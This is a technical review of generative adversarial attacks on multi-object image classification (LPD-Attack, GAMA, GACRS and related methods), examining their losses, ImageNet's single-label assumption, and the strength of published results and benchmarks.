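In the fourth row, the attack hides both objects, but it counts as a failure under a single-label test because "person" still has the highest logit. Its cross-entropy is almost the same as the clean picture's, while its binary cross-entropy is high.

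Binary cross-entropy is higher in the third row, where the classifier misses only the person, than in the last row, where all three decisions are wrong. Each label's term can grow without limit, so a generator can keep increasing the loss by moving one label's score further past the threshold. This is the same "winner-takes-all" problem that cross-entropy has across a batch, but within a single picture. With binary cross-entropy, the loss no longer depends on a single label, but increasing it doesn't guarantee that every label changes.

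### Does each object need its own mask?

Aich, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced LPD-Attack, a generative attack for pictures with several objects, in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that a single-object attack on such pictures would need a segmentation mask for each object, marking its pixels. They call the existing attacks impractical for these pictures because an attacker can't expect to have the masks.

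Their own experiments contradict this. To include GAP and CDA in the comparison, Aich, Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy and trained the generators on whole pictures, without describing any masks. On the 20-class Pascal VOC dataset, the adapted GAP still lowered the average accuracy of its surrogates from about 83% to 55%. Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) made the same change of loss in *GAMA*, a second attack for scenes with several objects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had already used GAP's generator against a multi-label model in their attack on chest X-rays.

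A mask would only hinder an attacker who wants to change every label, because it would reduce the number of pixels the attacker can use. The perturbation budget applies to each pixel value separately, so changing the person's pixels by 10 leaves the full budget available for the bike's pixels.

An attack can also change a single object's label by altering the whole image. Mahmood and Elhamifar describe a basic attack of this kind that sums binary cross-entropy over the chosen labels only, but it may change other labels as well.

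A weaker version of the claim holds. The original GAP and CDA losses use only one label, so they may leave the other objects recognisable. If the attacker has only a single-label surrogate and wants to attack the objects one at a time, it would help to isolate each object, for example with a mask or a crop. A mask can also confine the visible change to one object. Otherwise, the attacker needs a multi-label surrogate and a list of the objects in each training picture, though the surrogate's own predictions could probably replace the list.

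### Street scenes and crowded ImageNet pictures

The single-object assumption comes from classification, not from generative attacks in general. When GAP attacked street-scene segmentation, its loss covered a label for every pixel, so there was no single label to change. The comparison tables for LPD-Attack and GAMA both list GAP as a single-object method, which is accurate only for its attacks on classifiers.

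ImageNet does not fit the assumption well either. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the dataset's creators searched the web for each class name, then asked workers whether each result contained an object of that class, with instructions to ignore any other objects. The label therefore means that workers found an object of that class in the image, which may also contain many other objects.

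Several groups have since relabelled pictures from the 50,000-image validation set, on which most attack papers report their results. The table compares three of these efforts. The latest is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, also cites shares of 11.0% and 18.3% from two others.

| Relabelling | Pictures covered | Share with several valid labels |
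|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2020 | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | 50,000 | 14.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | 50,000 | 33.3% |

The 14.9% is Volkov and colleagues' count from the 2020 labels. Beyer and colleagues give about 29%, probably as a share of the 24,889 pictures they sent to human raters. They kept the old label for the rest because every model they used predicted it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16% from the same labels, as expected if it excluded the 3,163 pictures that received no label. It also reports about 48% for ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes.

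Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a second label. Tsipras and colleagues treat a car and its wheel as two objects. Beyer and colleagues include synonyms, such as the separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to a protocol that at first called for labelling every visible object. A range of 11% to 33% is therefore more accurate than any single figure.

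ImageNet's label often doesn't name the main object, either. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures in which Tsipras and colleagues found several objects, most annotators chose a main object other than the one ImageNet names. Classifiers partly learn these labelling habits. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, choosing a valid label at random would match ImageNet's label 29.9% of the time. Beyer and colleagues found that VGG-16, a common surrogate, matched it 60.0% of the time.

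The single-object assumption affects how we should read attack results. If an attack changes the label from "desktop computer" to "monitor", this raises both the fooling rate and the attack success rate, although the new label is also correct. Even without an attack, classifiers were about 10 percentage points less accurate on pictures with several objects, and Tsipras and colleagues found that this gap almost disappeared when they accepted the label of any object present. The effect is probably small for strong attacks, since they tend to produce labels unrelated to the picture, such as "jigsaw puzzle".

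These figures describe validation images, but generators learn from training images. Beyer and colleagues expect similar problems in the training set because its labels came from the same process. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set and note that it differs from the validation set. An attacker who wants a multi-label surrogate could still build one from ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a stronger classifier to give each training image several labels with their locations.

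### How per-image attacks handle several labels

Methods for attacking several labels existed before anyone built a generator to do it. Song and colleagues let the attacker name one set of labels to change and another to keep, then search for the smallest perturbation that achieves both. One of their methods adds a hinge penalty for each label on the wrong side of its threshold. Binary cross-entropy keeps rewarding the attack for lowering the score for "person" from −1 to −5, but the hinge penalty is already zero once the label crosses over, so the search can work on "bike" instead.

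Song and colleagues also attack the ranking of labels, which is useful when the attacker doesn't know the thresholds. The labels to remove must score below all the labels the attacker doesn't care about, and the labels to keep or add must score above them. Suppose the attacker wants to hide the person, keep the bike and ignore the car. If the logits are 2 for "person", 4 for "bike" and −3 for "car", the attack has to continue until "person" scores below "car". The researchers acknowledge that this condition can be harsh when there are many labels the attacker doesn't care about, and suggest applying it to only some of them.

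*Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) treats the attack as a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It uses the gradient of each label's loss to approximate how a small perturbation changes that loss. The program then finds the perturbation whose largest single change is as small as possible, subject to one constraint per label.

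Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, and changing them by r₁ and r₂ changes the "person" logit by r₁ + r₂ and the "bike" logit by r₁ − r₂. This example uses logits instead of losses. To bring "person" from 5 down to 0, the best solution lowers both values by 2.5, which leaves "bike" at 4. To bring both logits down to 0, r₁ must be −4.5 and r₂ must be −0.5. The largest change rises from 2.5 to 4.5 because both pixel values affect both labels.

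Zhou and colleagues report that their attack uses much smaller perturbations than earlier multi-label attacks and has a competitive success rate. However, the gradients describe a real network accurately only for small changes, so a solution to the linear program may not fool the classifier.

Some systems return a fixed number of labels, k, instead of applying a threshold. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, attack these by pushing every true label out of the top k. Their loss starts from

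max(0, highest score of a true label − score ranked k + 1),

which reaches zero only when no true label remains in the top k. With k = 1, the clean logits of 5, 4 and −3 give 5 − 4 = 1. Lowering "person" to 2 raises the loss to 4 − 2 = 2, so by this measure the change that fooled the single-label test is a step in the wrong direction. To make the loss easier to minimise, Hu, Ke and colleagues replace the single ranked score with an average over several ranks.

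Mahmood and Elhamifar found that when an attack must change some labels and keep others fixed, adding a loss to protect the fixed labels often produces gradients that oppose the attack. They instead remove from each step the part that would change the total loss on the fixed labels. In the example with two pixel values, lowering both by the same amount is a step with no such part, because it changes "person" without affecting "bike". They also attack additional labels where necessary, since an output that includes "car" but not "vehicle" would reveal the attack.

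In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite goal of making a classifier report as many labels as possible. They adapted eight of their nine attacks from single-label methods. Multi-step attacks did much better than one-step attacks, and a few could make the classifier report every label in the dataset under some conditions.

Each of these methods solves a new optimisation problem for every picture, so none produces a one-pass generator. The closest is a universal version of the top-k attack, in which Hu, Ke and colleagues minimise the average loss over a set of pictures. This produces one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any picture, but the pattern cannot adapt to the objects in that picture.

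An attacker could use any of these objectives to train a generator. The hinge and top-k losses depend only on the classifier's scores, so they would fit into step 5 of the common training loop. The linear program is harder to use because it outputs a finished perturbation, not a loss, but an attacker could still solve it for many pictures and train a network to reproduce the solutions, much as JAD learned from the results of per-image attacks.

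### Do feature objectives make the assumption?

The losses of LTP and BIA use no label, so they do not assume that an image has only one label to change. The assumption can still enter indirectly. Their surrogates were trained on single-label images, so the later layers may have learned to discard secondary objects. Nakka and Salzmann also chose LTP's layers by how well the attacks fooled other single-label classifiers.

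A loss without labels doesn't ensure that the generator disturbs every object. Suppose one activation responds to the person and another to the bike. Moving the first by 10 gives a squared distance of 100, while moving both by 5 gives only 50, so LTP's loss rewards disturbing one object strongly over disturbing both weakly. BIA's optional attention module comes closest to assuming a dominant object, because it gives more weight to positions where the total response is strong.

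These weaknesses may matter little in practice. When Aich, Li and colleagues trained generators on scenes with several objects, those trained with LTP's loss came within about one point of LPD-Attack's average result on multi-label victims. The surrogates were also multi-label classifiers, so the result is evidence only for LTP's loss, not for LTP as Nakka and Salzmann originally trained it on ImageNet.

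## How do attacks designed for several objects work, and what do they gain?

LPD-Attack and GAMA, which come from the same research group, train on everyday scenes from Pascal VOC or COCO instead of ImageNet, with a multi-label classifier as the surrogate. Neither loss uses the labels of the individual training pictures. LTP and BIA push the surrogate's middle-layer activations away from their clean values. LPD-Attack and GAMA, which are newer, also pull the activations towards a reference.

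### LPD-Attack: matching the wrong location

LPD stands for "local patch difference". A middle layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of locations, each with one activation per channel. In a street scene, the activations at one location may describe a person's head and those at another a bike's tyre. LPD-Attack trains the generator to change the picture so that the activations at the head's location resemble those of the tyre, or of any other part of the clean picture except the head.

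After the usual clipping, the surrogate processes the clean and altered pictures, and the method reads out the activations at several middle layers. It then adds two losses, each averaged over those layers. The global loss is the mean squared difference between clean and altered activations, as in LTP. The local loss compares single locations. Let q be the altered picture's activations at one location, c the clean picture's activations at the same location, and o₁ to o_R the clean activations at R other locations. The local loss is

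−log [ e^(q·c/τ) / (e^(q·c/τ) + Σ e^(q·oᵣ/τ)) ],

where the sum runs over the other locations and the temperature τ is 0.07. This is cross-entropy again, with locations in place of classes and the same location as the "correct" one. A loss of this form usually teaches a network to match corresponding parts of two pictures, so developers minimise it. LPD-Attack maximises it to break the match.

The next table gives this calculation for two other locations. The calculation assumes that every list of activations has been scaled to length 1, a step that does not appear in the published formula.

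| Similarity to same location | Similarity to first other | Similarity to second other | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 11.4 |

In the first row, the altered location still looks like itself. In the second row, it looks like another part of the picture and the loss is high, so the generator has to increase the loss. Aich, Li and colleagues say this in their text, but their printed algorithm, probably because of a misprint, subtracts the gradient, which would lower the loss and train the generator to leave the picture unchanged.

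The local loss has the same weakness as plain cross-entropy. Its gradient on the similarity to the same location is only 0.0008 in the first row, compared with 14.3 in the second, so locations that have already changed dominate training. More comparison locations help a little. With 128 others, all at a similarity of 0.2, the gradient in the first row rises to 0.08. In the ablation, 256 locations gave the best attack, but Aich, Li and colleagues used 128 to save training time.

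The local loss suits pictures with several objects in one respect, because it limits how much the generator can gain from any one location. If all similarities lie between 0 and 1, the loss for one location compared with 128 others cannot exceed about 19. Once a location nears that limit, the generator can gain more only by changing other locations, perhaps on another object. LTP's squared distance has no such limit, so it can keep rewarding changes in one place. However, LPD-Attack adds a squared distance to its local loss, so only part of its total loss is limited.

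Neither loss refers to objects. Aich, Li and colleagues note that a patch may cover part of one object or parts of several, and that two patches on the same bike also usually differ. The method could therefore train on pictures of single objects without modification.

### Almost no gain on multi-label victims

For multi-label victims, the score is the number of labels that are both predicted and true, divided by the number that are predicted, true or both. If a picture shows a person and a bike and the classifier reports a bike and a car, the score is one third. If the attack only hides the person, the score is one half. An average of 50% can mean that every picture keeps half its labels, or that half the pictures keep all of them and the rest keep none.

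The table gives this score for the first three groups of victims and ordinary accuracy under attack for the others. All the generators were trained on Pascal VOC with a budget of 10. GAP and CDA used binary cross-entropy.

| Victims | No attack | GAP | CDA | LTP | LPD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate itself | 83.3% | 55.2% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| Other Pascal VOC classifiers | 83.3% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 54.4% |
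| COCO classifiers | 67.3% | 40.9% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 38.7% |
| Small, simple pictures | 85.4% | 84.0% | 82.7% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Birds, cars and aircraft | 91.0% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet classifiers | 73.8% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 69.9% | 45.1% |

LPD-Attack leads LTP by about one point on multi-label victims and by 25 points on ImageNet classifiers. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the method's strength were handling several objects, since an ImageNet classifier reports only one label. (The paper describes all these figures as averages over three surrogates, but the last three rows match the results for ResNet-152 alone.)

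The scores on multi-label victims also look suspicious. GAP lowered the score of the ResNet-152 victim from 83% to 58.8% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, 58.9% with VGG-19, and 58.8% with DenseNet-169. A generator normally does best against the network it trained on. But in the ImageNet tests, the GAP generator trained against ResNet-152 lowered the classifiers' average accuracy by less than one point. Much of the multi-label drop may therefore come from a processing step that all the methods share, rather than from the perturbations they learned. That step could be the clamping of altered pictures to values between 0 and 1, though it would then have to work differently in the ImageNet tests.

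If so, the first three rows hardly test the attacks, and they are weaker evidence than they seem that GAP works on multi-label classifiers after a change of loss. The GAMA experiments are better evidence, because there the adapted GAP lowered its VGG-19 surrogate's score from 83.2% to 16.6%.

The large lead on ImageNet is also uncertain because, in the GAMA paper, LTP reduced accuracy to 43.6% with the same training set, surrogate, budget and victims. That is slightly better than LPD-Attack, which reduced it to 45.1%.

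Training on COCO gives a similar pattern. LPD-Attack and LTP were within a point of each other on all three groups of multi-label victims, with LTP ahead on two. On ImageNet classifiers, with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, LPD-Attack reduced accuracy to 27.5% and LTP reduced it to 42.4%.

Part of the advantage on single-label victims may come from using several layers. LTP attacks one layer, which Nakka and Salzmann chose using surrogates trained on ImageNet, and that layer may work less well with a surrogate trained on Pascal VOC. LPD-Attack did best with four layers and doesn't require a search for a single one. Aich, Li and colleagues also found that the global and local losses worked better together than either did alone, but they tested this only on Pascal VOC and COCO victims, so it is unknown how much the local loss contributes to the ImageNet result.

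### Targeting several labels

A targeted attack on a multi-label classifier has to specify a whole set of labels. To make the classifier output only "person", the attack must raise the "person" logit above the threshold and bring every other logit below it. Pascal VOC's 20 classes form more than a million possible sets, so training one generator per target, as TTP does, is feasible for only a few of them.

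The targeted version of LPD-Attack replaces the squared distance with binary cross-entropy for the target labels and minimises the total loss. Aich, Li and colleagues tested it with DenseNet-169 as both the surrogate and the attacked classifier, "person" as the target, and a larger budget of 16. It scored 35.0%, compared with 34.9% for CDA and 34.6% for GAP (higher means a stronger attack). These are weak results for an attack on a known classifier.

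The sign of the local loss may be partly responsible. Minimising the total also minimises the local loss, which rewards each altered location for matching the same location in the clean picture. As written, the objective therefore works to add the target label and restore the original features at the same time. Reversing the sign of the local loss would remove the conflict, but the paper does not describe this change.

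Some of the 35% may not be due to the attack. If the test uses the same multi-label score with "person" as the only correct label, an unaltered picture of a person and a bike scores 50%, and one of a person alone scores 100%. People are common in Pascal VOC, and the paper gives no score for clean pictures, so a difference of 0.4 points between methods is very weak evidence that one is better.

Some per-image methods let an attacker choose which labels to add, remove or keep. No generator-based attack, including the later ones, does this convincingly yet. Aich, Ta and colleagues tested GAMA only as an untargeted attack.

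### GAMA: a description of two absent objects

GAMA uses CLIP, a model that gives matching pictures and texts similar vectors, to choose a direction for the altered features. Before training, the attacker writes a text such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" for each pair of classes that appear together in at least one training picture, and computes CLIP's vector for each text. The attacker therefore needs the class names and a table of which classes occur together, but not each picture's labels during training.

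Each training step then works as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector i for the clean picture.
2. The method draws a random set of text vectors, as many as there are pictures in a batch (16), and keeps the one least similar to i. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, this might be the vector t for "a photo depicts car and bicycle".
3. The generator alters the picture within the budget.
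4. The surrogate turns the clean and altered pictures into lists of 512 activations, f and g, at one middle layer.
5. The method adds three losses and updates the generator to minimise the sum.

With all four vectors scaled to length 1, the losses are

- surrogate loss: cos(f, g),
- image loss: −‖g − i‖² / 512,
- text loss: [ ‖g − t‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖g − f‖) ] / 512.

The surrogate loss is the same as BIA's. The image loss pushes the altered features away from CLIP's vector for the clean picture. The text loss pulls the altered features towards the unrelated text. It also pushes them away from the clean features while the two are within a distance of 1.

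Aich, Ta and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this design. Each text names only two classes, however many the picture shows. Naming three would require a three-way table of which classes occur together, with 512,000 entries for COCO's 80 classes instead of 6,400. The surrogate's features must also have the same length as CLIP's vectors, 512 in the version they used, which restricts the choice of layer. They present this restriction as a convenience because it avoids LTP's search for the best layer, but a layer of the right size may not be a good one to attack.

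### Does CLIP's knowledge of objects matter?

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance ‖a − b‖² equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b). Leaving out constants, the three losses therefore add up to

cos(f, g) + [ cos(g, i) − cos(g, t) ] / 256 + max(0, 1 − ‖g − f‖) / 512.

The terms that involve CLIP have 1/256 of the weight of the surrogate loss, and Adam cannot correct this imbalance. If the code follows the published formulas, GAMA should behave almost like BIA at a different layer.

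It is also unclear what cos(g, t) measures. The vector g lists how strongly 512 channels of the surrogate respond, while t is a point in CLIP's embedding space. CLIP was not trained together with the surrogate, so numbers at the same position in the two vectors have no particular connection. A high cosine therefore does not mean that the altered picture resembles a car and a bicycle. The text vector may only provide a somewhat arbitrary direction in which to push the altered features.

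GAMA's results with different versions of CLIP fit this suspicion. The table averages the reported scores over six Pascal VOC classifiers and six ImageNet classifiers.

| CLIP version | Pascal VOC victims | ImageNet victims |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (GAMA's standard) | 32.7% | 19.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 25.0% |
| RN101 | 48.9% | 32.8% |
| RN50 | 49.2% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 50.1% | 34.2% |
| BIA, without CLIP | 49.0% | 35.8% |

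The published table lists ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but its figures for ViT-B/16 match GAMA's main results with VGG-19, so the BIA row above also uses VGG-19.

ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have nearly the same design, but the first cuts a picture into squares of 16 pixels and the second into squares of 32. Both learned from the same pairs of pictures and texts, so they should give similar results if GAMA benefited from CLIP's knowledge of objects. But changing from one to the other removes all of GAMA's advantage over BIA on Pascal VOC and most of it on ImageNet. Aich, Ta and colleagues conclude that transformer versions of CLIP work better than convolutional ones, but in their own results on Pascal VOC, a transformer version has the worst average.

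Random variation between training runs does not explain the difference, since five runs with ViT-B/16 gave averages between 31.1% and 33.9% on Pascal VOC. This version evidently works well with the surrogate, but the reason is unclear.

The ablation does not settle the question either, because it has no version with only the surrogate loss at GAMA's layer, which would show how much CLIP adds. It starts with the image loss alone, then adds the text loss, then the surrogate loss. The attack became stronger at each step, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 victims and on Pascal VOC and ImageNet pictures. BIA is the closest substitute, but its developers selected the layer it attacks for a different surrogate, so BIA and GAMA differ in both the layer they attack and the use of CLIP.

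### How large is GAMA's lead?

The following table compares GAMA with the best of four earlier methods (GAP, CDA, LTP and BIA), all trained on the same scenes with a budget of 10. The multi-label victims are six classifiers for the training dataset, including the surrogate. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

| Training set | Surrogate | Multi-label, best earlier | Multi-label, GAMA | ImageNet, best earlier | ImageNet, GAMA |
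|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | VGG-19 | 49.0% (BIA) | 32.7% | 35.8% (BIA) | 19.6% |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-152 | 52.8% (CDA) | 37.5% | 36.4% (BIA) | 22.4% |
| Pascal VOC | DenseNet-169 | 55.8% (BIA) | 49.2% | 36.7% (BIA) | 26.1% |
| COCO | VGG-19 | 17.7% (LTP) | 18.5% | 17.1% (LTP) | 19.8% |
| COCO | ResNet-152 | 27.5% (BIA) | 27.4% | 24.5% (LTP) | 23.2% |
| COCO | DenseNet-169 | 26.7% (LTP) | 14.3% | 29.5% (LTP) | 12.0% |

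With Pascal VOC, GAMA was clearly ahead every time. With COCO, it had a large lead only with DenseNet-169. With ResNet-152 it was roughly level, and with VGG-19 it fell behind LTP. This last result contradicts the paper's claim that GAMA beat its closest competitor in all cases on ImageNet. The same LTP generator also did better than GAMA's on Pascal VOC classifiers (33.9% against 36.2%, where lower is better) and on object detectors.

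Object detectors are a more demanding test of whether an attack affects every object, because they must locate each one. Aich, Ta and colleagues attacked four detectors trained on COCO and reported mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Training set | Surrogate | Best earlier method | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
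| Pascal VOC | VGG-19 | 0.244 (CDA) | 0.170 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-152 | 0.264 (BIA) | 0.121 |
| COCO | VGG-19 | 0.113 (LTP) | 0.187 |
| COCO | ResNet-152 | 0.129 (BIA) | 0.117 |
| COCO | DenseNet-169 | 0.152 (LTP) | 0.056 |

Without an attack, the detectors' average score was 0.594. GAMA's generator trained on Pascal VOC against ResNet-152 cut that average by about 80%, even though neither the generator nor its surrogate was trained for detection. DETR, a transformer-based detector, fell from 0.607 to 0.080. The earlier methods were also effective, and after training on COCO, the best of them lowered the average about as much as GAMA did with two of the three surrogates.

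GAMA's generators trained on Pascal VOC reduced average accuracy to between 56.6% and 61.3%, depending on the surrogate, across nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft and two of small, simple pictures. The best earlier methods reduced it to between 64.6% and 69.5%. GAMA's lead of 5 to 9 points is smaller than on ImageNet but consistent.

Training against all three surrogates at once did not help. The combined generator left Pascal VOC victims with a score of 43.6%, which is worse than the 32.7% with VGG-19 alone and the 39.8% average of the three separate generators. The same happened with COCO. Aich, Ta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of the three networks may not provide complementary information. In BIA, by contrast, adding surrogates lowered accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft by more than 20 points. GAMA's text vector could be one reason for the difference, because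 the features of all three surrogates have to move towards the same 512 numbers although their channels have different meanings.

### Several objects, or better transfer?

GAMA's lead over the best earlier method is smaller on victims that output several labels than on ImageNet classifiers, which suggests that its advantage does not come from handling several objects. Averaged over the three surrogates, the generators trained on Pascal VOC lead by 12.7 points on multi-label victims and 13.6 points on ImageNet classifiers. For the generators trained on COCO, the leads are 3.9 and 5.3 points.

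Comparing training sets suggests the same conclusion. GAMA's lead over earlier methods is less than half as large when they train on COCO as when they train on Pascal VOC, even though COCO scenes tend to be more crowded and should therefore favor a method that learns from relationships between objects. This comparison is less clear-cut because COCO is also much larger, and the extra pictures may have helped the earlier methods catch up.

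A more direct test is to remove the multiple objects from GAMA's training. In the PDCL-Attack paper, Yang and colleagues retrained GAMA on ImageNet, which labels one object per picture, with the single-label VGG-16 as the surrogate. Accuracy on nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft fell to 48.6% under GAMA and 51.1% under BIA. On eight ImageNet classifiers, it fell to 40.9% and 42.9%. When the same trained generators were applied with smaller perturbation budgets, from 6 to 9, GAMA led BIA by 3.1 to 3.9 points on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers.

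GAMA's CLIP losses thus seem to help a little even without labelled scenes of several objects, which suggests that part of their benefit is ordinary transfer. However, the 2-point lead over BIA is not much larger than the variation between BIA's training runs. GAMA's lead was 16 points with Pascal VOC and VGG-19, and the rest of that lead may come from the scenes, but the two experiments also differ in the surrogate, the victim models and the amount of training data.

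PDCL-Attack, which compares CLIP's vectors only with each other, worked better than GAMA's mixture. With the same kind of hand-written text, it reduced accuracy to 46.7% on the first group and 40.4% on the second. The cosine in its loss has a clear meaning, but PDCL-Attack also uses each picture's true label and CLIP's gradients, which GAMA does not.

To test whether the gains come from handling several objects or from better transfer, someone could train the same generator with the same loss, surrogate and number of pictures, once on whole scenes and once on crops that each show a single object, then count how often the victim model still predicts each original object. Neither Aich, Li and colleagues nor Aich, Ta and colleagues did this, and neither group reports how often an attack removes all the true labels from a picture. Until someone does, better transfer explains the published results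 at least as well as handling several objects does.

### GACRS: choosing texts and pictures more carefully

*Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026) introduced GACRS, a method that keeps GAMA's basic idea but addresses two of its weaknesses. The paper argues that drawing texts at random biases the guidance and that naming only two categories does not suit crowded scenes.

As an example of the bias, suppose that one text in ten is a very poor match for a given picture. A random draw of 16 texts contains none of these 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16), and GAMA then uses a text that is only moderately unrelated to the picture. Some texts will also come up repeatedly while others hardly appear. GACRS groups objects into clusters and uses the clusters to sample its texts, to make them more varied and relevant.

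GACRS also uses curriculum learning, in which the generator trains on easier pictures first and more complex ones later. The usual training loop instead draws batches at random throughout.

According to the paper, GACRS consistently outperforms comparable methods within one dataset, across datasets and across tasks, which would make it the strongest generator designed for several objects so far. As with GAMA, though, better results alone would not show that the improved texts help specifically with several objects. Curriculum learning could benefit a generator trained on single objects just as much.

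### Adding a saliency map

In *A Generative Adversarial Approach to Adversarial Attacks*, Soor, Pramanick and colleagues (2025) tried to make GAMA's changes to a picture less visible by combining its text loss with the generator of an earlier attack, SSAE (Symmetric Saliency-based Auto-Encoder). In this generator, an encoder compresses the picture, one decoder produces a perturbation, and another produces a saliency map showing where the perturbation should be strong. The map presumably scales the perturbation at each pixel, though the published equations add the perturbation to the picture directly.

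The training loss has three parts:

- **Saliency loss.** The method rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and penalises its overall size, so the perturbation should concentrate in small regions.
- **Norm loss.** This penalises any difference in length between the surrogate's clean and altered feature vectors.
- **Contrastive loss.** As in GAMA, this pulls the altered features towards an unrelated text and pushes them away from the clean features.

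The norm loss compares only the lengths of feature vectors, although Soor and colleagues describe it as reducing pixel differences. It therefore favours changes in direction over changes in length, much as BIA does. By the published figures, the saliency loss is very weak. A 224 by 224 map of ones has a norm of 224, which the weight of 0.00001 reduces to about 0.002.

On Pascal VOC, the combined attack did slightly worse than GAMA. Its average score over three surrogates and six victims was 41.0%, compared with 39.8% for GAMA (lower is better). It did better than GAMA with ResNet-152 as the surrogate (32.5% against 37.5%) and worse with VGG-19 and DenseNet-169. The paper says its method deceives classifiers better "in almost all cases", but its table shows a lower score than GAMA's in only 6 of the 18 surrogate-victim pairs.

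Even this comparison probably favours the newer attack. The scores for GAMA and the other methods match those that Aich, Ta and colleagues published for a budget of 10. Soor and colleagues give the limit on their perturbations as 0.2 in one passage and 0.1 in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are budgets of 51 and 25.5.

The evidence for better image quality comes from pictures of single objects. The next table gives DenseNet-121's accuracy under attack and the structural similarity (SSIM) between clean and altered pictures, which is 1 when they are identical. DenseNet-121 was also the surrogate. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

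| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 SSIM | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMA | 48.4% | 0.74 | 42.1% | 0.71 |
| SSAE, without CLIP | 7.1% | 0.97 | 14.8% | 0.97 |
| Combined attack | 34.3% | 0.92 | 35.5% | 0.96 |

The combined attack beats GAMA on both measures, but the original SSAE beats the combined attack on both. Adding CLIP's guidance to the saliency-based generator therefore weakened the attack without making its changes less visible. CLIP might still help the attack transfer, which these tests do not measure. Soor and colleagues did not include SSAE in their Pascal VOC comparison, and they give no figures for their claim that their altered pictures look closer to the originals than GAMA's.

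The wording of the texts made little difference. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, four phrasings gave scores between 5.9% and 6.4%. The shortest, which contained only the two class names and the word "and", was slightly less effective than the others.

### Keeping the generator's features stable

In *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026) group GAMA with other general-purpose attacks and improve them all in the same way. They examined the generator's internal features and found that its early layers preserve the outlines of objects while later ones blur them, so the perturbation may fall on parts of the picture that matter less to other classifiers.

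To measure this, they divided the generator's features into foreground and background and compared the result with a mask of the true foreground. Overlap is the area both masks cover divided by the area either covers. For GAMA, it fell from 36.6% in the early layers to 31.6% in the late ones. Attacks that transferred better tended to have a more stable overlap.

Their method, SCGA, trains a generator alongside a second copy called the teacher. After each step, the teacher's weights become a weighted average of their previous values and the generator's current weights:

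teacher ← η × teacher + (1 − η) × generator.

With η between 0 and 1, this smooths out short-lived changes. An extra loss penalises the generator when the cosine similarity between its early features and the teacher's falls below a threshold. The attack's loss on the surrogate stays the same. After training, the attacker uses the teacher as the generator, so altering a picture takes no longer than before.

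The addition made the overlap more stable for five of the six attacks. For GAMA, the overlap's standard deviation across the generator's layers fell from 2.46 to 1.41 points. LTP was the exception, with a rise from 2.59 to 2.98. Jeong and colleagues nevertheless report better transfer across the methods they tested, so the stability of the overlap may explain only part of the improvement.

This approach does not distinguish one object from another. A foreground mask treats a person and a bike as a single region, so a generator could keep that region's outline while disturbing only the person.

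## How do the methods compare under equal tests and against defences?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods they compare. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues instead published tests of more than a hundred attacks under shared settings. Their benchmark includes no generator designed for images with several objects. The main evidence on those generators still comes from the LPD-Attack and GAMA papers, which disagree about how well the older generators work.

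### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark measures attack success rate on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation budget of 16. It tests attacks against eight standard classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. ResNet-50 is also the default surrogate.

The published average covers all 13 victims. The table also gives separate averages for the seven standard classifiers other than ResNet-50 and for the five defences.

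| Attack | Kind | All 13 | Seven standard | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Generator | 75.1% | 87.5% | 52.7% |
| CDA | Generator | 69.6% | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| DSVA | Generator | 58.5% | 68.9% | 42.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 52.2% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| ADA | Generator | 44.1% | 53.5% | 25.2% |
| OPS | Per-image | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| DRA | Per-image | 86.4% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| BFA | Per-image | 71.6% | 80.7% | 52.3% |
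| Ten-step gradient attack | Per-image | 27.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% |

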